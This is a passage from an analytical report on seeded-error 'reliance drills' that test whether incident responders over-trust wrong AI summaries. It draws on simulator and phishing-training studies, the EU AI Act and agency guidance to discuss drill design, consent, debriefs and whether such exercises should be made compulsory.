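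No single safeguard is reliable enough. Suppose a hospital plants 2,000 errors a year in draft emails, and doctors accept 40% of them. If the block on sending these emails fails once in 200 times, four false emails reach patients (2,000 × 0.4 × 0.005). If the correction comes too late for a quarter of these, one patient a year may act on false advice. That may be tolerable if the error is in the date of a routine check-up, but not if it is in a drug dose. The risk could be higher, because one software fault might disable both the block and the correction.

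### Protecting the means of misleading responders

Hunter and colleagues instructed the model to give false answers and not to remind users that it was misleading them. If a company builds this function into its AI for drills, an intruder could use it against the company. For example, the person who raised the sodium hydroxide dose could make the AI say the sensor was faulty.

Airports restrict access to comparable controls. European Union rules (2023) require that only authorised people can change the settings of metal detectors. A patent for a *Threat image projection system* includes access control and passcodes. An AI drill function should be off by default and need two people to switch it on. It should work only for listed incidents, switch itself off at a set time and record each use in a log that its users cannot edit. The bank rules set a similar time limit by requiring testers to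 have "kill switches" tied to the scope and date of the test.

An even safer method leaves the AI unchanged and uses a separate exercise tool to display false text that people wrote beforehand. The AI then needs no deceptive mode, although the tool needs the same protection that such a mode would.

Organisers should also protect the results, because a list of the false summaries that fooled the night team would help an attacker. When a responder reports a suspicious summary during a drill, someone has to compare it with the planted text before dismissing the report, because the summary may be the result of a real fault or attack.

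### Consent, secrecy and morale

Drills deceive participants, so organisers need to decide what to tell them beforehand. One option is to tell staff that drills happen but not when. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) did this in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, which involved sending simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company. Employees generally knew that the company sent such emails, but not that they were part of a study. A university ethics board waived individual consent, partly because a warning would have changed people's behaviour and failing had no serious consequences. Afterwards the company explained the study and gave people 60 days to withdraw. Only 14 did, but this is weak evidence of approval because anyone who ignored the message stayed in.

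A fair notice for AI drills would tell staff that some AI data may be false, which kinds of work are exempt, who will see the results and how the organisation will use them. The notice may make people a little more careful, but this effect will probably fade if the drills are rare. Keeping the whole programme secret would work only once or twice before staff found out, and they might then feel tricked. Employees cannot refuse an employer as freely as a volunteer can refuse a researcher, so it is also worth getting agreement from staff representatives. A large organisation in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) had a committee of trusted staff meet before each phishing campaign to reduce its psychological impact.

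Research on how phishing tests affect morale is mixed. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) summarises research in which most employees felt shocked, surprised or angry with themselves when they learned they had missed a simulated attack. It warns that reprimands may damage trust in the employer and make people afraid to report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found mostly positive attitudes in interviews with 25 employees, but these were volunteers at a company that had run such tests for years. Some had mistaken the tests for real attacks that the company's IT department had stopped.

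Hunter and colleagues worry that staff may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment. An organisation can watch for this by giving staff the same anonymous survey before the first drill and every few months afterwards. It can also track how often staff report doubtful AI output, since a fall might mean they have become afraid to speak up.

### Individual results and discipline

At many European airports, officers who notice too few projected weapons must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. This rule is more defensible for airport officers, who see many test images, than for most incident responders. The security analyst in the earlier example, who meets 12 planted errors a year, would need more than eight years to meet 100. Even then, an analyst who caught 88 of the 100 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*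 (2026) adds that records of who repeatedly fails phishing tests reflect both lasting differences between people and real changes in behaviour, so they are a poor guide to whether someone has improved.

Team results are often more useful than individual ones because one person's report can protect everyone. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study of more than 14,000 employees, found that employees' combined reports allowed fast detection of new phishing campaigns. The equivalent measure for an AI drill is how soon anyone challenges the false summary and whether the rest of the team hears about it. Team results can hide a person who needs help, but organisers can give people their own results privately.

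Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning and moving to a training course only if someone keeps failing. If many people fail, they suggest changing the system, for example by adding fail-safes or, in an extreme case, removing the AI. Mild consequences may do no harm. In the Swiss study, emailing the employee with their manager copied in, and requiring training after a second failure, prevented repeat mistakes about as well as immediately showing a training page. This result may not hold for harsher penalties, which could teach people to hide their mistakes. An operator who realises at 02:50 that the summary was wrong has to say so at once, even if that means admitting they followed it. The organisation should therefore promise in writing, before the first drill, not to use the results for discipline.

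### A debrief that does not teach distrust

Hunter and colleagues recommend a debrief after each drill, partly because participants may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. They want participants to learn that AI systems make mistakes but can also notice illnesses a doctor might overlook.

A general message like this is easy to forget, so the team should review real examples. Under the bank rules, attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and an AI drill can do the same. The water company's team could go through the incident minute by minute, see when the second sensor and the contractor's login became available, and discuss why the false summary seemed believable. It should then look at a sound summary from the same session, ideally one that included something the team had missed.

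The team also needs to know how often the AI is wrong in ordinary work. Suppose organisers falsify five of the 50 summaries in a session, and the AI gets one more wrong by itself. The team sees a 12% error rate, but the AI's own rate is about 2%. Unless someone explains the difference, people may go back to work expecting six times as many errors as they will actually see.

The exercise should teach operators a specific check. For example, before accepting an AI summary that dismisses an alarm, an operator could open one source that the summary does not cite. This takes a minute or two and leaves the operator free to use the AI for everything else.

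People who caught the error also need feedback, because some may have caught it by distrusting everything. Airport screening systems give such feedback routinely. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages officers see when they find a projected weapon, miss one, or raise an alarm when nothing was projected. After an AI drill, organisers can check for overcorrection by including accurate AI summaries in the next exercise. If a team used to accept 90% of them and now accepts 70%, the debrief has probably made the team too distrustful.

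## Whether the exercises reduce over-reliance

An exercise can reveal that a team follows wrong AI advice but do nothing to change the habit. To find out whether drills also reduce over-reliance, researchers would have to train only some responders with them, then test everyone on new AI mistakes. Hunter and colleagues outlined such an experiment when they proposed reliance drills in 2024, but nobody appears to have published one since. The closest evidence comes from a small simulator study and from phishing tests on thousands of employees. In the simulator study, practice with failures prevented one kind of error but not another, and in the phishing tests, training achieved little.

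### The trial that nobody seems to have run

Hunter and colleagues suggest recruiting about 150 or more medical students and giving each an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers would randomly assign the students to three groups.

| Group | What the students receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | No AI |
| 2 | AI advice on every question, generated in advance |
| 3 | The same advice, except that organisers make it wrong on one or two unscored questions and tell students straight afterwards how they did |

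The AI would sometimes lack information that the students had, as it might in real work. If students in group 3 followed bad advice less often than those in group 2, the drill would have reduced over-reliance. If group 3's overall score was lower than group 2's, the students in group 3 might have become too suspicious of good advice.

Hunter and colleagues would measure over-reliance by counting the questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it. With 50 students in each group, many such questions would arise by chance. If 60% of students could answer each question correctly with or without AI, the group without AI would still do better on about 34 of 75 questions. Comparing the two groups' average scores on the questions where the AI's ordinary advice was wrong would be more informative.

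Hunter and colleagues mention an optional fourth group, which would get the planted mistakes but no feedback. This group seems essential, because without it nobody could tell whether students improved because they met a mistake or because someone told them about it. The trial should also retest the students some weeks later. Someone who has just fallen for a false diagnosis will probably be careful for the rest of the hour, but an organisation needs to know whether they will stay careful over the next month.

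### Practising with an aid that fails

The experiment most like a drill is in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

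The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. The experimenter told them after each round how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the test that followed, the students dealt with 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

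| What the aid did | Error | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had also seen alarms fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, first time | Missed the fault | 80% | 18% |
| No alarm, second time | Missed the fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Made the wrong repair | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had seen the alarm fail in training did much better than the others the first time it failed in the test. By the second time, the others had caught up, presumably because most of them had now missed a fault themselves. Responders could therefore learn the same lesson from a real incident, but in a drill their first mistake does no harm.

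The training did not measurably help with wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2006, with the opposite result. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. If the water company's drills contain only false summaries, its teams may get no better at noticing an attack that the AI never flags.

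More checking is not always enough. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. A debrief for such students should cover how to interpret the evidence, since they already know where to find it.

The study was very small. The figures for the first missed alarm are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, and a comparison of groups this small could easily fail to detect a moderate reduction in wrong diagnoses. The students were also tested on the same day they trained with the aid. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The study's result and the review's conclusion can both be true if training makes such errors rarer without eliminating them, as it did for missed alarms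 in the study.

### What phishing tests suggest

Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills to simulated phishing, which researchers have tested on a far larger scale. In the 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees described earlier, Lain and colleagues showed a training page to half of the participants whenever they fell for a simulated email. That half later took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the half that saw no page. The training seems to have increased dangerous actions by about 27%.

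A false sense of security may explain this. Among survey respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Reliance drills could have a similar side effect, because analysts who learn that organisers plant errors in the AI's output might assume that someone is also checking for real ones.

In their later, six-week study, Lain and colleagues found that training reduced mistakes, but no more than the emails copied to managers did. Few employees read the training material. Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefited from the reminder that phishing exists, and that most mistakes came from inattention, not ignorance. Sending the material a day later, when people might be less busy, worked about as well as showing it immediately, and rewards for reporting emails made no observable difference.

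In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months in 2023. They compared four kinds of training page with an error page without training. On average, training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered much more. One fake message about vacation policy fooled about 31% of the untrained group and 30% to 32% of the training groups.

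Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one but did not finish. They may have learned something, or people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since finishing a static page brought no such benefit. But fewer people finished the interactive exercises, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

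These results are a poor guide to exercises in a simulator, because phishing training interrupts people who are trying to do something else and can close the page. A security team in a two-hour exercise has set the time aside, works on the kind of incident it handles in its job and discusses the result with a facilitator. These conditions are much closer to those in the spacecraft study, where training had a large effect.

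Unannounced drills in ordinary work resemble phishing tests more closely, because planted errors are rare, people encounter them while busy, and the feedback may be a short on-screen message. The phishing results give little reason to expect such drills to change behaviour much, although the drills could still measure it.

Most organisations also could not detect a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found. Suppose drills reduced the share of teams that accept a wrong summary by a tenth, from 50% to 45%. By the formula used earlier, detecting this would take about 1,560 teams in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the one on missed alarms in the spacecraft study would take about a dozen.

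Changing the email program helped far more than training did. In the 15-month study, employees who saw no warnings on suspicious emails took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a detailed one. A warning on doubtful AI summaries might work equally well, but only if there is a way to identify the doubtful ones. The researchers already knew that the emails were fake, whereas an AI summary that wrongly reports a sensor fault may give no sign of uncertainty. The water company could have software compare the two pH sensors and display a warning whenever a summary reports a fault in one of them but both show the same rise.

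### Correcting people who fail

Hunter and colleagues suggest a course for people who keep failing drills, which would teach methods such as checklists and guided reflection. Phishing research offers little support for courses aimed at the people who fail most. Lain and colleagues found no significant improvement when a company required its most susceptible employees to complete training. Ho and colleagues describe another study, in which employees who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years took an intensive mandatory course and still failed more often than their coworkers. These employees started from a much higher failure rate, so the course may still have helped them.

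Courses for people who fail can also seem to work when they do not. Suppose 100 analysts each have a 50% chance of catching any planted error. About 50 fail the first drill and take a course that teaches them nothing. About 25 of them then pass the next drill by luck, so the course appears to have helped half of its students. To avoid this mistake, an organisation can randomly pick half of those who failed, send them on the course before the next drill, and compare their results in that drill with those of the other half, who take the course afterwards.

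Training only the people who have failed also makes little sense. In the healthcare study, a median of 10% of employees failed any one test, but more than 56% failed at least once in eight months. Hundreds avoided seven fake emails and fell for the eighth. An analyst who catches one false summary may likewise miss the next, so the whole team should attend the debrief.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

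Organisations can also change how responders use AI in their daily work. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the AI is.

Designers who want people to consider the evidence often use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer straight away. For example, the system may ask for the user's own decision first, delay the AI's advice or show it only on request. Ashktorab and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the methods that worked best, so an organisation should expect complaints and not choose a design by asking users which they prefer.

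The benefits are less clear when the AI writes text. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study of answers about company benefits, half of the AI's suggestions were false. On some tasks, participants had to write their own answer first, read the source document first or use highlighting that linked the AI's text to the document. These methods improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from false suggestions. Participants who had to write first on some tasks also used more AI text on the others. Ashktorab and colleagues think these participants may have been making up for the earlier effort. If so, answering first may help only while the system requires it, and practising it in exercises may not create a lasting habit.

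In an incident, the main drawback of answering first is the time it takes, but the operator might otherwise spend some of that time waiting for the AI. At the water company, the operator could use the two minutes between the alarm and the AI's summary to check the second sensor and write down a likely cause. If the summary gives a different cause, the team has a specific question to settle.

Checklists take little effort to add, and Hunter and colleagues recommend them for military operators who review an AI's analysis of threats. There seems to be little direct evidence that they reduce over-reliance on AI. A vague item such as "verify the summary" may well fail, since adding the word "Verify" to an aid's instructions made no measurable difference in Skitka's flight experiment. An item that names the remote-access log gives the operator a specific source to check.

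### Teaching people how often the AI is wrong

Responders also need to know which advice to doubt, and the AI's overall error rate doesn't help much with that. Suppose the water company's AI writes 1,000 summaries and 20 are wrong. An operator who knows only that 2% are wrong has no reason to check one summary rather than another. If records show that 15 of the errors were among the 100 summaries that blamed a sensor, the operator could catch three-quarters of the errors by checking only those 100. Feedback about which kinds of summaries are most often wrong also seems not to have been tested directly, but it addresses the problem Guo and colleagues identified, that people follow the AI on the wrong cases.

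General education about AI may be less useful. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

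When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI might make responders defer to it more.

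The experiment gives only weak support for that prediction. Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to right and wrong answers together, so a rate of 25% may reflect better use of good advice. They did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people with different backgrounds may differ in many other ways. The figure for experts also rests on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9. Still, organisations should not assume that staff who have taken an AI course will catch more errors. They can test this by running the same exercise before and after the course.

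### When correction goes too far

Any of these remedies can make people reject good advice, which does more harm the more accurate the AI is. Suppose an AI gives correct verdicts on 950 of 1,000 alerts, and training helps analysts catch 20 more of its 50 mistakes. If they also reject more than 20 additional correct verdicts, about 2% of the 950, they will make more wrong decisions than before. If missing one of those mistakes is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection, they could reject up to 200 additional correct verdicts before the training did net harm.

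People who are good at finding errors in AI output can still doubt output that has none. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked participants to judge whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors, and scored both missed errors and unnecessary doubt. Participants tended to judge flawed output more accurately than error-free output.

Training should therefore encourage people to check the advice rather than reject it. An operator who checks the second sensor before accepting a correct summary loses only two minutes. But constant checking adds work. In the spacecraft study, students who had seen alarms fail looked up information about 19 times a minute while nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 times for the others. Responders with several jobs to do may not be able to keep that up for a whole shift.

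### When trainees should have AI

Experienced staff may lose a skill, but trainees may never acquire it, and their results with AI can hide this. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), randomised studies reliably find that AI improves people's work while they have access to it. The experiments that measured learning have had about a thousand participants at most.

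*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,000 high school students. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards to protect learning removed almost all of this harm, so the harm depended mostly on how the AI helped.

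Two more recent studies fit this explanation, although neither proves it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Their skills developed less when the AI replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. Stronger programmers may use AI to practise more, and others to avoid practising. In both studies, people chose how to use the AI, so those who relied on it most may already have been slower learners.

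Two trainees can produce equally good work with AI even when one has learned much more than the other. An exercise without AI is a direct way to reveal this difference, and an organisation could require trainees to pass one before they work a night shift with AI.

Trainees may also be easier to mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, the online participants made more mistakes than the tutors in most conditions with AI advice, but the groups did not differ significantly when neither had AI advice. Some knowledge of the job seems to help people resist bad advice, which is a reason to teach the basics before introducing the AI.

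Trainees can use AI in other ways from the start. In *EduSOC*, the simulator in which language models play a student's colleagues, each colleague knows only some of the facts about the incident. The one who handles accounts, for example, can discuss failed logins but cannot investigate malware. A separate program generates the facts and the models only convey them in conversation, so students have to decide whom to ask and what the answers mean.

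Fifty students on three university courses took the same ten-question test before and after a 90-minute session.

| Students | Knowledge before, out of 10 | Knowledge after | Change in confidence, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 security postgraduates | 6.00 | 7.95 | +0.26 |
| 20 IT and management undergraduates | 6.60 | 6.90 | +0.37 |
| 11 management undergraduates | 7.18 | 7.27 | +0.62 |

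The postgraduates learned the most but gained the least confidence. The management undergraduates learned almost nothing, yet their confidence rose more than any other group's. The study had no comparison group, so even the postgraduates' improvement might have come partly from seeing the same questions twice. Some students complained that the AI colleagues were vague or inconsistent. EduSOC is a promising way for trainees to practise investigating, but the study did not test whether they could later recognise a wrong AI summary.

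For the water company, this evidence favours introducing AI in stages. New analysts could work through their first few incidents without AI. Next, they could write down their own diagnosis before seeing each AI summary. Later, they could practise with summaries that are sometimes wrong and alarms that sometimes fail to sound. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence with incident responders. The company could try it with half of its next intake, then give all the new analysts the same exercises six months later, some without AI and some with deliberate errors in the AI's output.

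## What guidance and law ask for, and what organisations do

Official bodies have begun to warn that people may rely too heavily on AI and lose the skills to work without it. They usually recommend raising awareness, training staff and having a fallback plan. An organisation can do all of these and still not know how its responders would cope if an AI summary were wrong or unavailable.

### Guidance for plants and utilities

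In December 2025, the lead cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which would include the water company.

The agencies list "AI dependency" among the risks. Operators who rely on AI too much may overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The agencies recommend testing, monitoring and fail-safes for other risks, such as unreliable output, but the only remedy they list for dependency is staff education.

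They say teams should learn to check AI output against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and should know what to do when the output is wrong. At the water company, checking would mean looking at the second pH sensor or testing a sample by hand.

The agencies also want operators to be able to work without the AI. Any process that uses it should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how poor its output must be before they stop using it. Incident response plans should cover how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on people who can still do the work, and the agencies do not ask for an exercise to test whether they can. Even with a good plan for manual operation, the water company could have a night team that needs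 until 04:10 to find the intruder, a problem that a withdrawal scenario would reveal.

The agencies argue that keeping a human involved in decisions also keeps people trained for emergencies, but this depends on what the human does. The airline pilots described earlier supervised their navigation computers on every flight and still struggled to navigate without them.

The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The water company's assistant only recommends recalibrating the sensor, so it formally makes no decisions. But if operators accept nearly every recommendation, the assistant is making the decision in practice. A seeded error would show how often this happens.

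The agencies give two other pieces of advice that would make exercises easier to run, although they give them for other reasons. They advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off. Without such a contract, operators may be unable to run an unaided exercise on their own equipment. The agencies also advise operators to test new AI on separate equipment before using it in live operations. A company that has already built such a test system could use it to run an afternoon exercise for a night team.

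### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system.

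Article 14's awareness requirement is easy to meet. A supplier might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, but a similar warning did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight experiment. The article does not require anyone to measure reliance.

Its one concrete demand about checking applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, but those pairs shared the task. Separate checks may work better, and an exercise with false matches could test this.

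According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An exercise would be a good way to demonstrate competence, but the law does not require one.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The effect on responders would depend on the kind of AI data they use:

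| AI-provided data | Probable status under the Act | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities for dispatching ambulances | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Alarm analysis at a public waterworks | High-risk if the AI is a "safety component" | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alerts in hospital software | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
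| Summaries of security alerts at an ordinary company | Probably not high-risk | None |

It is hard to predict whether the water company's assistant would count as a safety component. The amended definition covers components that are meant to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency and has no bearing on safety. A supplier could describe the assistant as a convenience that saves operators from reading logs. But whether its failure would endanger anyone depends largely on whether operators believe its mistakes, so the results of a seeded-error exercise could be relevant to whether the Act's strictest rules apply.

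The Act may also discourage companies from running such exercises. If an organisation has reason to think a high-risk system could endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. A company might have to do this if its teams accept most false summaries in an exercise, but would have nothing to report if it never ran one.

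Suppliers and users of every kind of AI system must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it, but the European Union removed that obligation in July 2026, citing the burden on smaller companies. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee any particular level. A short online course might well be enough to comply, even if it had no effect on how people respond to a wrong summary.

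### Qualifying military operators

Some of the most demanding advice about personnel concerns the armed forces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied AI systems that help commanders make decisions. Its recommendations to commanders, which are not military rules, include thorough training for all operators and formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. CSET also recommends that units using the systems renew their certification regularly, and that each unit have an officer who records flaws in the AI and mistakes by its users.

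An examination can test what people do as well as what they know, but only if it includes the right tasks. CSET warns that language models can mislead users by stating false information confidently and inventing justifications for it. An operator could repeat that warning in a written test and still accept an invented justification soon afterwards, much as the pilots in the engine fire experiment acted against the rule they later endorsed. A better examination would mix sound and false AI recommendations and include some tasks without the AI, which would make it a with-and-without exercise.

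Regular certification can also catch failures that a single examination would miss, because AI tends to fail in conditions that differ from its training data. A unit that used AI well in one region may need another test before relying on it elsewhere. Records of past mistakes would be a good source of realistic errors to seed in that test.

### Exercises that governments offer

Government exercises about AI have so far dealt mostly with the AI itself going wrong. CISA ran two tabletop exercises in 2024 with technology companies, US agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises mainly aimed to find ways to share information about incidents in AI-enabled systems and to improve plans for responding to them. The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and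 with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

The AI was therefore the compromised system in the exercise. Participants could do very well by reporting the compromise to the right agencies, without anyone learning whether their control-room staff would have noticed the AI's false output.

*Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, is a guide for businesses that want to hold their own discussions. Three to five people spend an hour on one of three invented cases: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may be unfair, and a grant application, written with AI, that contains false claims and citations. The facilitator introduces new developments as the group talks, and the session ends with the group agreeing on one to three actions. The guide describes the sessions as learning, not assessment.

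The grant application comes closest to testing reliance on AI, because the group discusses how staff should check AI-written work under time pressure. But the participants do not have to find the errors themselves. A company could write a version in which participants have ten minutes to approve or reject the application before learning that some of the citations are false. A second group could check a similar application that they know a person wrote, with the same errors.

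The guide does contain a useful technique for any tabletop exercise. When someone says "we would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is. The water company's facilitator could ask similar questions when an operator promises to check the logs. The answers would at least show whether the operator knows which log contains the contractor's login and has permission to open it.

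Some organisations have gone further and taken the AI or automation away, as in the Air Force experiments, hospital computer drills and manual flying described earlier. Each covers only part of what a full set of exercises would.

### What security teams say and do

In almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews with security practitioners, over-reliance received the highest rating of five risks, above invented facts and leaks of confidential data. The researchers had chosen the five risks and acknowledge that presenting them to participants may have made these risks seem more important. Despite the high rating, a few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

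The participants blamed human factors more than the technology. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive wording and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One manager also expected people to skip a review because the model had worked well, then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

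Organisers can build several of these factors into an exercise, for example by running the same scenario at the start and end of a night shift, or by giving some teams a false summary with a fluent explanation and others the same conclusion with no explanation. A gradual change in habits is harder to reproduce in a single exercise, but repeating equivalent exercises every six months might detect it.

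The safeguards that participants favoured were often not the ones they had in place:

| Safeguard | What participants said about it |
|---|---|
| A person checks the output | Most emphasised it, and some described it as standing practice |
| The model looks up the organisation's own data before answering | Nearly all mentioned it, but only one reported using it |
| Further training of the model on security data | Proposed as a remedy for many problems, but nobody had done it |
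| A second model checks the first | An idea for the future |
| Regular awareness training for staff | An idea for the future |

The one safeguard in common use is a human check, which over-reliance on AI weakens, so a security team that depends on it should want to know how well it works. A simulator could provide what one security chief said a SOC lacks, a safe environment in which to see what happens when an analyst blindly trusts a wrong answer.

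One engineer disagreed, arguing that over-reliance would not matter if models never made mistakes. That is true, but a model that is very good and still imperfect may make over-reliance harder to notice, because analysts who see one error in a thousand summaries have little reason to keep checking and little practice at recognising errors.

Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which senior and junior analysts judge alerts under time pressure, some with a language model's help and some without. Researchers would vary whether the model's output includes reasons, sources or a level of confidence. The results could also settle a disagreement among the participants in their study. Many wanted models to provide explanations so that analysts could check the reasoning, while others pointed out that a model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

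### Whether to make the exercises compulsory

The best argument for compulsory exercises is that existing duties are hard to enforce without them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers know that they tend to trust AI too much. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect bad output, step in when necessary and override it correctly.

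The second method is essentially a seeded-error exercise. Checklists are much cheaper, but a company could tick the item about over-trust after sending its staff one email. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

Voluntary exercises also have a predictable weakness, because the company pays for them while its customers would bear much of the harm from a missed attack on a waterworks. Many of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study felt strong commercial pressure to adopt AI quickly, and a test that might delay adoption is easy to postpone. There is also precedent for making tests compulsory, since many countries require airports to project false weapons onto X-ray images.

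The staff time an exercise takes depends on what a rule demands. Suppose the water company has six teams of three people, and each team works through three two-hour scenarios. This takes 108 hours of responders' time (6 × 3 × 3 × 2), plus the organisers' work, and would probably reveal the most common problems. If the regulator instead demanded statistical proof that wrong summaries do not cut the success rate from 80% to 50%, most companies could not comply, however much they spent. The water company would need about 42 teams, as calculated earlier, and 504 hours of responders' time even if each team worked through only two scenarios.

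AI updates add to the time required. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often organisations should repeat such tests, or whether a new version of the AI or a change of staff should trigger one. Repeating the six-team exercise after monthly updates would take 1,296 hours a year. An annual exercise would be manageable, but its results might apply to an AI system that the company no longer uses. A reasonable compromise would be a full exercise each year and a short test with a few seeded errors after a major update.

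Box-ticking is a more serious objection, because a pass mark gives companies a reason to make the exercise easy. Suppose a rule requires each team to catch at least four of five seeded errors. A team that catches realistic errors 60% of the time has a 34% chance of passing. The company can raise that chance without making the team any better at its job. If the rule allows retests with new errors, the team has a 71% chance of passing within three attempts. If the company chooses more obvious errors, which the team catches 90% of the time, the team has a 92% chance of passing at the first attempt.

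The lack of good evidence that drills change behaviour also weakens the case for a rule meant to train people. It matters less if the rule is meant to measure how people perform, because a company can use the results to change the system. For example, it could stop letting night teams dismiss an alarm based only on the AI's output.

A general requirement for every organisation that uses AI would be premature on this evidence. It would also go against the direction of EU law, which has just relaxed a much lighter duty. It is easier to defend a narrow requirement for responders who have little time, whose mistakes could kill people and whose decisions take effect without review by anyone else. This would probably include ambulance dispatch and the control of drinking water, but not most office uses of AI.

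Langer and colleagues suggest a cheaper combination, in which auditors start with a checklist and ask for an empirical test only if the answers are unclear. But a company with excellent paperwork might never be tested. The possible harm from a wrong decision would be a better basis for requiring a test than the quality of the documents.

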